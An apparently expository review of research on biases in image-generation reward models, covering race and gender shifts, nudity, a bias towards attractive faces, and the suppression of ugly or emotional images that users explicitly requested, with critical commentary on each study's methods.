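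A second measure avoids the nudity classifier. It uses a program that labels each part of a person in the picture to calculate the share of the visible person that is bare skin, not counting the face as bare skin. PickScore increased this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men, close to the ratio of 2.7 for flagged pictures, so the classifier's bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, bare skin isn't always sexual, and the flagged pictures include those at the "low" level.

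PickScore may have inherited this bias from the Pick-a-Pic users whose choices trained it. These users wrote their own prompts, and some evidently asked for sexual pictures, since an earlier audit cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. PickScore appears to reward more revealing pictures even when the prompt is innocent, but nobody has checked whether these users also preferred them in such cases.

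### People whose race or gender changes

In the second test, the prompt leaves race and gender open, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators often don't produce a varied set of people for such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black woman. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate three reference pictures for each combination of four races, two genders and fifteen occupations. They then adjusted the noise to make the resulting picture more similar to the references, as measured by CLIP, for 200 steps with a prompt that named the gender and another 200 with the neutral prompt. The reward optimisation started from this adjusted noise.

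To label the people in the pictures, they used the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of people who stated their own race and gender. They averaged CLIP's image vectors for the portraits in each of eight groups, such as Asian women, and gave each generated picture the label of the group with the closest average.

With HPS, 89.2% of people who didn't start out as White became White, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. More than 80% of people who started out as Black became White with HPS and with ImageReward. People who started out as White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of women into men, and CLIP more than 26%. These averages combine all occupations, so they don't show whether the women who became men were mostly pilots and firefighters or also nurses.

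The reward may not cause all of this. The generator usually depicts doctors as White, so the researchers had to search for noise that produced a Black doctor. Disturbing that noise at all might make the generator return to a White doctor, which would also explain why White people stayed White.

The researchers also used the same procedure to lower the reward, which helps to separate the two explanations. Most people who weren't White kept their race, and with HPS and ImageReward some people of other races became Black. If any disturbance restored the usual White doctor, lowering the reward should have done so too. The direction of the reward therefore matters, and this is better evidence than the neutral baseline provides. It still doesn't show how large the reward's effect is, because raising and lowering a score may move the noise by different distances. The labelling method also must assign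 each picture to one of the eight groups, even if lowering the reward has spoiled it.

The paper reports no accuracy for this labelling method. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a related method, in which CLIP compares a picture with written labels. On generated faces whose race and gender the prompt had specified, CLIP was right about race 95% to 96% of the time and about gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace, a popular tool, was right 88% and 93% of the time. Random errors at these rates could not explain why 76% or 89% of people were labelled White.

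Classifier errors that lean towards one group would distort the results more. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found that DeepFace leaned towards the label "White" for generated people in four of six occupations. If HPS brightens a picture, a classifier could mistake the lighter skin for a change of race. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that gender classifiers' errors also vary with race, which makes the count of women in the images who became men less certain.

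The labels also overlap with two of the rewards. HPS was built from CLIP, so raising its score could move a picture's CLIP vector towards the White average by more than the face visibly changes. ImageReward was built on a different network, BLIP, and still turned 76.1% of the people White, so the overlap can't be the main explanation. Having people label a few hundred before-and-after pictures would settle most of these doubts.

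### Scores for matched images

The second half of the study generates nothing. It scores existing sets of matched images in which mainly the person's race or gender differs. CausalFace contains faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people at work, and PAIRS covers various professions and settings. The prompts are short, such as "A photo of a dishonest person" or "A photo of a nurse". For each reward model, dataset and prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fit a regression:

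score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

They first rescale the scores so that one unit is a standard deviation. The gender coefficient β₂ is the average score of women minus that of men. A value of 0.5 for "A photo of a nurse" would mean women score half a standard deviation higher than men. The coefficient β₃ measures the effects of a combination, such as a penalty for Black women beyond the separate effects of being Black and being a woman.

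Prompts that named an occupation produced most of the largest gaps. On average across the reward models, they made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the biggest gender differences and 23.4 of the 30 with the biggest combined effects of race and gender. The effect was strongest for the plain faces in CausalFace. It was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or a workplace gives the reward model something else to match with the prompt, and many of the largest gaps in that dataset came from words such as "poor", "meek", "seductive" and "terrorist".

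The researchers treat a coefficient as a real difference if it is significant at the 5% level. With so many prompts, some coefficients would reach that level by chance, so patterns that repeat across prompts are more convincing than the result from any single prompt.

They also rank the racial groups within each matched set, with 1 for the highest score, and average the ranks. HPS and ImageReward put White people first and Asian people last in every dataset, even for prompts such as "dishonest". These two models therefore seem to raise the score of a White face whatever the prompt says, rather than link White people with good qualities, and such a bonus doesn't cancel out in training. VQAScore instead ranked White people first for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones.

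A rank gives the order of the groups but not the distance between them, so a tiny but consistent gap looks as serious as a large one. The images also aren't perfectly matched. They can differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and the software that made them may draw some groups better than others. Mannering and colleagues raise the same concern about their own edited faces. If the software draws White people better, a reward model that responded only to drawing quality could appear to prefer them.

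### Scores that follow US employment

For each occupation, Abdel Magid and colleagues compare the gender gap in scores with women's share of the jobs, as recorded by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two are correlated. Men tend to score higher for occupations that mostly employ men, and women for those that mostly employ women. But men also score higher for a substantial number of occupations where most workers are women, while women don't score higher for occupations where most workers are men.

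A reward that has correctly learned who does a job can still make a generator less accurate about it. The base model has usually learned from its own training pictures that most nurses are women, and the reward adds the same correlation a second time. Suppose women make up 90% of nurses, both in reality and in the base model's pictures, and the reward gives pictures of women one extra point. With a KL penalty weight of 1, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1, and 96% of the nurses in the generated pictures are women.

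### From raters' choices to tuned video generators

Noise optimisation works on one picture at a time, with little to keep it close to what the base model usually produces. Preference training changes weights that are used for every prompt, often with a KL penalty that limits drift from the base model. The noise results can therefore show which way a reward pushes, but their percentages don't predict how a tuned generator would behave. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not tune any weights, partly because of the computing required.

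Cai and colleagues studied video generators, using 42 activities such as baking, fishing and reading. They first examined the raters' preferences. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, 26 activities had usable pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman, and raters leaned towards men in 18 of them. In Pick-a-Pic, they leaned towards women in 11 of 18. This is weak evidence that raters prefer either gender. If each activity were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic.

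The paper also reports a strong preference for White people, based on shares of 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But these shares don't establish a preference without a comparison with how often raters were shown images of White people.

To test the reward models, the researchers used FLUX to generate 100 pictures for every combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. They used the reward models to score each picture against a prompt that left out the gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies", and measured how many standard deviations higher pictures of men scored than pictures of women. They then used the reward models to tune a video generator called VCM-VC2, passing the gradient of each frame's score back into its weights. Three vision-language models voted on the gender and ethnicity of the person in each video after labelling 16 of its frames.

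As a more direct test, they also built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of those FLUX pictures. Each pair matched a man with a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man was always labelled as preferred in one model's dataset, and the woman in the other's. Both datasets also included the same face-free pairs from HPDv2. The share of men in the table below is calculated from the paper's bias scores.

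| Reward used for tuning | Men's lead in reward score | Men's share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| none (VCM-VC2) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The two purpose-built rewards provide the clearest evidence in either study that a preference in the data can pass into a generator's weights. Their training data differed only in which gender was preferred. The generator trained with the reward that preferred men showed men in 98% of its videos, while the one trained with the reward that preferred women still showed men in 65%, because the base model strongly favoured men to begin with.

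The ready-made rewards fit this account less well. HPSv2.1 favoured women less than a seventh as strongly as the purpose-built model did, and its average preference wasn't reliably different from that of plain CLIP. Yet tuning on it reduced the share of men slightly more than tuning on the purpose-built model did, so something other than the measured gender preference must have contributed. HPSv2.1 may also favour some other feature that is more common in pictures of women, which would fit the shift towards younger and more feminine faces that researchers have seen in tuned image generators. The study didn't include a control in which the video generator was tuned on a reward with no gender preference, which would have shown how much the share of men changes anyway.

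The effect also depends on the rest of the training. Cai and colleagues compared the generator VideoCrafter-2 with T2V-Turbo-V1, which other developers had tuned from it using HPSv2.1 and two video rewards. The share of men rose from 88% to 92%, even though HPSv2.1 alone had cut it sharply in VCM-VC2. The other rewards may have outweighed HPSv2.1, or differences in training may explain the result.

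The two studies' results on ethnicity conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks White people highest. In Cai and colleagues' test, HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of seven ethnic groups and Middle Eastern people the highest, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. HPSv2.1 scored Latino people highest. The studies used different pictures and prompts, and Cai and colleagues' pictures show whole scenes, in which clothing and setting can vary along with the person's ethnicity. The preference for White faces is hard to describe as a fixed property of the reward model, because it appears in one set of images and reverses in another.

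Tuning changed the ethnicity of the people in the videos much less than their gender. White people appeared in 89% of the videos before tuning, 87% after tuning on HPSv2.0, 93% after HPSv2.1 and 88% after PickScore. These percentages are converted from the figures in Cai and colleagues' paper, which gives each group's share minus an equal share. The paper defines an equal share as one seventh, but its figures only add up if the equal share depends on how many groups appeared in each generator's videos. It concludes that HPSv2.1 made White people less over-represented, although the share of White people rose. After tuning on either version of HPS, nearly everyone who was not White was Middle Eastern, and the few Black and East Asian people in the base model's videos had disappeared.

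These shifts of a few points are close to the smallest the labels can reliably detect. In a check of 400 videos, the automatic labels matched the majority of three human annotators 99% of the time for gender but 83% for ethnicity. Labelling errors that stayed the same before and after tuning would partly cancel in the comparison, but tuning also made the videos steadier, which could change the errors. The large changes in gender are much larger than the labelling error.

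Some evidence about race comes from Mannering and colleagues, who tuned the weights of a face generator on PickScore and compared 1,000 images made from the same starting noise before and after tuning. Faces that a classifier had labelled as non-White often became White. PickScore left the share of White people in Cai and colleagues' videos almost unchanged, so the same reward's effect on race can differ between generators.

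## Studies that follow one bias through to the finished images

Most of the evidence so far concerns a single step, such as a skewed score on fixed images or a change in a tuned generator. Two research groups have each followed one bias through several steps. Mannering and colleagues studied how attractive faces affect raters, reward models and generators. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, studied requests for ugly, rough or sad pictures, in which users explicitly reject conventional good looks.

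### Ranking faces for quality

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces and then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

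The deception let the researchers compare two real photographs that participants believed a generator had made. Neither photograph contains a generator's mistakes, so if people judged only how well a picture was made, the more attractive face should have no advantage. The researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences for each participant. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and when asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Faces rated as trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity had no significant effect.

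The bias was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), but that result is fragile. Each person saw only one wording, so the test compares two small groups. The test was also one-sided, meaning it covered a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold.

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just put it first. Ratings from a separate group would remove this problem. The photographs may also differ in quality. None has CelebA's "blurry" label, but professional lighting could improve both the picture and how attractive the face looks.

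### From rankings to a leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as LMArena turn people's votes into Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise wins and losses. A lead of D points predicts that the leader will win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one point of score.

To see how far attractiveness could distort such a ranking, Mannering and colleagues formed two teams from their study, one with the less attractive photograph from each set and the other with the more attractive generated face. Both teams started at 1,500 points, and the researchers replayed the participants' choices in random order 10,000 times. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the researchers instead matched the more attractive photographs against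 the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons.

The second lead is smaller partly because the two sets of faces differed less in attractiveness. In the first contest, the generated faces had an average attractiveness rating of 67.9 and the photographs 34.1. In the second, the photographs averaged 63.5 and the generated faces 53.7. A straight line through the two results gives about 3 Elo points per point of attractiveness, and a lead of about 19 points for generated faces as attractive as the photographs. On this rough estimate, attractiveness accounts for most of the 124 points.

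The researchers chose these teams to expose a weakness, and they don't claim to have measured the distortion in any existing leaderboard. Many prompts on a real leaderboard don't involve faces. If portraits made up a tenth of the comparisons, a generator that had this advantage only on portraits and was evenly matched on everything else would lead by about 12 points overall.

### Editing one feature of a face at a time

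Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models share the raters' bias. They used an image-editing network to alter 100 CelebA-HQ faces on 40 labelled attributes, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", changing one attribute at a time by four random amounts. Each reward model scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly the scores rose with the "attractive" edit, and which other attribute correlated most strongly with the scores.

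| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | outside the top five | blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | outside the top five | heavy makeup (−0.33) |

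Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five models trained on human comparisons. Several of these models were built from CLIP, which does not show this pattern. This suggests that the bias came from the human choices.

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward has the weakest bias because its raters received instructions that stressed fidelity. This fits the effect of wording in their study, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in its underlying network, prompts and rating procedure. When they replaced the generic caption with a description of each face written by a language model, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared. For the other four models, the correlation usually weakened but remained.

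The editing network could have improved the picture while making the face more attractive, for example by smoothing blotchy skin. The researchers therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of these models trained partly on photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. They then fitted a regression that discards weak predictors as its penalty rises. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next strongest attributes dropped out at 0.25.

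One pair of images shows that a bias toward attractive faces can outweigh obvious defects. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, made an attractive face with misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin. GPT-Image-2, a 2026 generator from OpenAI, was given a blurred copy of that picture and made an unattractive face with no obvious artefacts. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion picture higher. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

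### Generators that make faces more attractive

Mannering and colleagues then used gradient methods to tune two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. They made 5,000 pictures after each of three passes through the training data. In both cases, the faces became younger and more feminine during training, and their average predicted attractiveness rose.

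The researchers measured attractiveness with a classifier they trained on two sets of labelled photographs, CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500. It matches CelebA's yes-or-no labels 81% of the time. Tuning also removed some artefacts, so part of the rise in attractiveness scores may reflect better-drawn faces.

An independent audit gives reason for caution about such classifiers. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared faces from 27 generators with photographs, using three automated measures and ratings from 550 people. Two of the measures were trained on the same label sets as the classifier above. The automated scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61. Between versions 6 and 8 of the commercial generator Midjourney, the automated measures showed the gap between generated and photographed faces shrinking, while human ratings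 showed it growing from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

Female faces also scored an average of 0.45 standard deviations higher on the measure based on CelebA. A shift towards feminine faces could therefore raise predicted attractiveness by itself.

The raters in that audit scored faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures as 0.34 to 2.06 points more attractive than photographed faces, even though the prompts never mentioned looks. This confirms that generators produce unusually attractive people but doesn't show that preference training is the cause, because the generators also differ in training data, filtering and design. Mannering and colleagues' tuning runs are better evidence about the cause because they compare each generator with its own base model.

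Noise optimisation produced the clearest conflict with a user's request. The researchers used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and made 5,000 pictures per generator, adjusting the starting noise 20 times to raise the HPSv2.1 score, which should reward a closer match to the prompt. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo, which had been less successful at making unattractive faces to begin with.

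A classifier error is unlikely to explain an increase as large as PixArt-α's. Alvero and colleagues found that automated measures are poor at finer comparisons but clearly separate faces generated from requests for attractive people from those generated from requests for unattractive people. Ordinary drift is also unlikely to explain the increase. The starting noise was random, so disturbing it without a reward should have produced more faces like the unattractive ones PixArt-α was already making.

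Mannering and colleagues conclude that preference alignment effectively removes the ability to generate unattractive faces. Their experiment supports this only for pictures optimised without changing the generator's weights. The generator, PixArt-α, could still make an unattractive face without the optimisation. They didn't report giving the same prompt to the generators whose weights they had tuned.

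### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the reward scores. Their aim was for a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. The adjusted score is:

adjusted score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

The classifier supplies the attractiveness value. The method chooses β₀ and β₁ to jointly minimise the squared change in the scores and the mutual information between the adjusted score and attractiveness. Mutual information is zero when knowing how attractive a face is does not help predict its adjusted score.

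They generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, from prompts that didn't mention attractiveness. For every combination of generator and reward model, they fitted the correction on 1,000 of the faces and tested it on the other 9,000. The table gives the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness before and after the correction.

| Reward model | FLUX.2 | LongCat | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image |
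|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

The correction reduces the correlation between the scores and the classifier's measure of attractiveness, but this is an easy test, because ordinary linear regression could have brought that correlation to exactly zero on the pictures used for fitting. The method corrects only for what the classifier detects, so people's ratings of attractiveness may still predict the scores. If the attractive faces in these sets are also better drawn, the method removes some of the credit for good drawing as well.

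The researchers didn't tune a generator on the corrected scores. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the correction would at best remove the bonus for an attractive face, when the score should penalise one.

### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Guo and colleagues tested a much wider range of unflattering requests. They took 300 everyday captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They took a list of visual qualities from VisionReward, a reward model that breaks human preference into separate parts such as lighting, colour and emotion. For each caption, they picked two to four qualities at random and had a language model rewrite the caption to request the bad end of each. A caption about a cat might become a request for a blurred, noisy and distorted cat picture.

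Each generator made one picture from the ordinary prompt and one from the altered prompt. The researchers scored both pictures against both prompts, which gives four scores per pair:

| | Scored with the ordinary prompt | Scored with the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from the ordinary prompt | usual quality | does a clean picture still score well when the user asked for a rough one? |
| Picture from the altered prompt | how far conventional quality fell | does the requested picture get the credit? |

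The two scores in the left column show whether the generator followed the altered prompt. If it did, the second picture should score much lower than the first by conventional standards. The scores in the right column test the reward model, which should score the requested picture higher than the clean one.

The researchers used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to label which picture in each pair fitted the altered prompt better, and dropped ties. The table shows how often each scorer's choice matched Qwen3-VL's label.

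| Scorer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 97% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91% |
| GPT-5-Chat (AI judge) | 85% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS, original version | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, usually scoring the clean picture higher even though the prompt asked for a rough one. The complexity of the prompts alone can't explain this, because BLIP and CLIP, which are older and smaller networks, did well.

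PickScore agreed with Qwen3-VL as often as GPT-5-Chat did, so Guo and colleagues' claim that reward models in general perform very poorly on this task is too broad. The differences between reward models are roughly what one would expect from how their raters worked. PickScore's raters chose among pictures they had asked for, while the guidelines for HPSv2 and HPSv3 played down the match to the prompt. A model that learned those guidelines faithfully would give high scores to clean pictures that ignore the prompt.

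The labels come from an AI model, Qwen3-VL, though the researchers checked them against human judgments. Eighteen volunteers each judged ten of 40 examples and agreed with the model on 92% of those that weren't ties. The check left out pictures that might upset people, so it provides the least evidence about the darkest requests. Nearly every prompt also appears to have asked for the rough picture in the pair, so a scorer that generally favored rough pictures would have done well too. The results don't show how often BLIP would have picked the clean picture when the prompt asked for one.

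### Anger, fear and *The Scream*

On a conference poster about the same research, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a separate test of emotion. They edited a happy face to look sad, angry or afraid and checked whether reward models picked the face that matched the prompt.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
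| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the happy face the higher score 81% of the time. It scored one face 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid. Editing can leave flaws, and a reward model could give the edited faces lower scores because of them. A fairer test would start from neutral faces and edit them to show each emotion, including happiness, so that every picture went through the same process.

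DanceFlux, a version of the generator FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, often produced neutral or happy faces when the prompt asked for a negative emotion. Guo and colleagues also gave DanceFlux and another relative of FLUX prompts for political art on subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher in all 20 pairs they compared, even though they thought it had turned the criticism into something polished. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because DanceFlux was tuned on an earlier HPS model and would be expected to score well on HPSv3, and because the judgement that its pictures had lost their critical force is the researchers' own.

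*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores for real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, although the prompt for the Matisse named Fauvism, the style Guo and colleagues assign to it. Ordinary pictures from Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3. About 10,000 artworks from a research collection also scored well below AI-generated pictures, and some reward models ranked them below images from two early generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini. Professional photographs that are deliberately blurred, dark or dreamlike also rank below images from many AI models on HPSv3.

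These reward models learned mostly from AI-generated pictures and photographs, so they may be unreliable on paintings. Guo and colleagues accept this but argue that the harm is the same whatever the cause, because low scores discourage generators from making such work. That would follow if a generator imitating Munch received similarly low scores during training. They didn't test this directly with the paintings, and their comparison of tuned generators with base models is more relevant to the question.

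### Tuned generators and their base models

The table below uses HPSv3 to measure conventional appeal, always with the ordinary prompt. A large drop means the generator made its picture less appealing when asked to. The figures for ordinary requests are calculated from the other two columns of Guo and colleagues' results.

| Generator | Ordinary request | Ugly request | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
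| DanceFlux (HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux (following complex prompts) | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| the same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| the same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground v2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

The three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium give the cleanest comparison because they share a base model, and the two tuned versions also share a training method, Flow-GRPO. Tuning on the object test GenEval left the drop almost unchanged, while tuning on PickScore nearly halved it. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than whether the model was tuned at all.

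But the PickScore effect is smaller on other measures. The drop was only 14% smaller than the base model's on scores from a separate model that grades visual qualities without seeing the prompt, and BLIP scores showed that the pictures matched the altered prompts as well as before. The tuned generator probably still produced most of what the prompt described, in a more polished form.

DanceFlux shows a much larger effect. Its drop is about a third of FLUX.1-dev's, and its BLIP score for the altered prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.81. In about 64% of pairs, Qwen3-VL rated DanceFlux's picture for the ugly prompt as no better a match for that prompt than its picture for the ordinary one.

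A standard test of prompt-following would have missed this. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind DanceFlux, reports that FLUX's GenEval score rose from 0.659 to 0.687 after training on both HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Training on HPSv2.1 alone lowered the score to 0.561 and gave pictures an unnatural, "oily" look. Adding CLIP evidently helped the generator draw the right objects but did not preserve its ability to draw them badly on request.

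Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference to their results. Omitting it may be part of the reason DanceFlux changed so much. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that leaving out the penalty when training on PickScore made the images far less varied, though it didn't lower their quality. The two tuned generators also differ in base model and reward, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect.

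Playground v2.5 doesn't belong in a comparison of this kind. Guo and colleagues treat it as a heavily tuned version of SDXL, but Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024) say in *Playground v2.5* that they trained it from scratch. Because SDXL's colours were muted, they changed how training adds noise to pictures, and much of the model's vivid colour comes from that change. They also tuned it on pictures users had rated highly. Its higher scores could come from any of these choices, and its drop is slightly larger than SDXL's. FLUX.1 Krea, which did best in the FLUX family with a drop of 4.4, started from a different, rawer base model than FLUX.1-dev.

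PickScore usually gave the requested ugly picture a higher score than the clean one, yet the generator tuned on it became less willing to make ugly pictures. This may be because training prompts rarely ask for ugliness. The generator would then learn from thousands of ordinary prompts that polished images score higher, and would make them even when asked for ugly ones. If so, a reward model that scores ugly pictures correctly isn't enough, and developers would also need to include prompts for such pictures in the training. Nobody has yet tested this by tuning one generator with and without those prompts.

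### Is majority taste a sensible default?

Guo and colleagues argue that the reward models do what their developers built them to do, which is identify conventionally pleasing pictures, but that this goal is wrong. In their view, a better model of average taste would only do more harm. They accept that an average preference exists as a statistical fact, but they object to using it to overrule a particular person. They compare this to a machine that sorts pineapples and throws out the sour ones even when a customer has ordered a sour one. They also suspect that developers sometimes avoid dark or critical images to protect their own reputations rather than their users.

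One argument for following majority taste is that most prompts leave many details open. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" hasn't specified the light or colour, so the generator must choose them. A developer who knows only what most people like will disappoint fewer users by choosing that. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that users welcome this. They showed thousands of users pairs of pictures made from real prompts, and Playground v2.5 won 4.8 times as often as SDXL.

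That ratio may overstate how much users agreed. At least seven people judged each pair, and a picture won only if it led by two votes or more. If every vote had a 60 percent chance of going to the favored side, seven-person panels would have produced a ratio of about 4.4 to 1. A lopsided ratio is therefore possible even when a large minority prefers the other picture.

This defence may hold for open prompts, but it doesn't cover the prompts in the two studies. A user who asks for an unattractive face, or for a blurred and gloomy street, has already made the choice that a default would otherwise make. When HPSv2.1 scores reward a generator for returning an attractive face anyway, majority taste overrides the user's request. Such requests may be rare, as defenders could reply. Guo and colleagues' prompts don't settle this, because a language model wrote them from a list of bad qualities and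 nobody needed the pictures. If the requests are rare, the fault affects fewer people, but each of them still gets the wrong picture.

Some requests for disturbing pictures are harmful, and a developer may have good reason to refuse them. Guo and colleagues agree, but they distinguish material that targets or endangers people from material that is merely bleak or unpleasant. Giving a blurry cat a low score does not help enforce that distinction. A refusal also lets the user know that the request failed, unlike a clean picture returned without explanation.

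The explicit prompts also count against part of Guo and colleagues' diagnosis. Most reward models take the prompt as input, and their developers asked raters to consider how well the picture matched it. Penalising a picture for being what the user requested is therefore at least partly a failure at the developers' own task. HPSv3's 38% would be a success, though a regrettable one, if reward models had been built only to find pleasing pictures. It is hard to say how large a part of the **problem** this failure is, because neither study showed raters an explicitly ugly prompt and asked which picture they preferred. If raters would choose the clean picture, the reward model inherited the bias from them. Otherwise, it predicted their preferences wrongly.

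Nano Banana's results suggest that developers can please most users without ignoring the others. Its ordinary pictures scored about as well as FLUX.1-dev's, yet it made the ugliest pictures when asked. Google hasn't published enough about the model's training to explain these results.

The disagreement is harder to resolve for prompts that leave the look open, partly because generated pictures affect people who never asked for them. Alvero and colleagues had 570 people assess job applicants, varying the kind of photograph on the profiles but not the written qualifications. Participants who saw AI-generated faces alongside real ones advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, while those who saw only real faces advanced 77.4% of the same candidates. The researchers had picked generated faces that people rated as highly attractive, so typical output could have a smaller effect. The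 experiment also can't separate the effect of attractiveness from that of other differences between generated and real faces. Still, users who are happy with attractive defaults may be putting other people at a disadvantage that a vote among users wouldn't take into account.

Other papers object to fitting present taste at all. *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* argues that people should not want AI to be fully aligned with human values in aesthetics. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* illustrates the objection with a hypothetical reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s. The model would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score, which would have correctly predicted the painting's reception but not reflected its importance. This is a good reason to doubt that popularity measures artistic worth. It is less help to a developer choosing a reward, because many of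 the paintings that Parisians disliked were presumably bad, and a model trained in the 1860s could not have separated those from the good ones.

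## What developers report from large-scale training

Most of the experiments so far tuned a generator on one reward or a few. Companies that release generators train them in many stages and combine several rewards, so their reports show which faults occur in practice and how developers respond. Krea, which makes image tools, has described such faults in its own training but published few measurements. Arena Intelligence, which runs the LMArena leaderboard, has published much more detailed results.

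### Krea's explanation of the "AI look"

Krea (2025) released the open weights of the generator FLUX.1 Krea, with an account of why so many generated pictures look alike. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* lists the usual signs of this "AI look", including waxy skin, overly smooth textures and generic compositions.

Krea partly blames the scorers that developers rely on. According to LoraAI's summary, *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, Krea considers LAION-Aesthetics strongly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. The summary includes no scores or test images as evidence. Taylor and colleagues found in their audit that captions mentioning women were over-represented among high-scoring web pictures, which offers some support for the claimed bias towards women. They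 didn't measure blur, softness or brightness. Anyone could test the claim about backgrounds by blurring them in a few hundred photographs and scoring each picture before and after.

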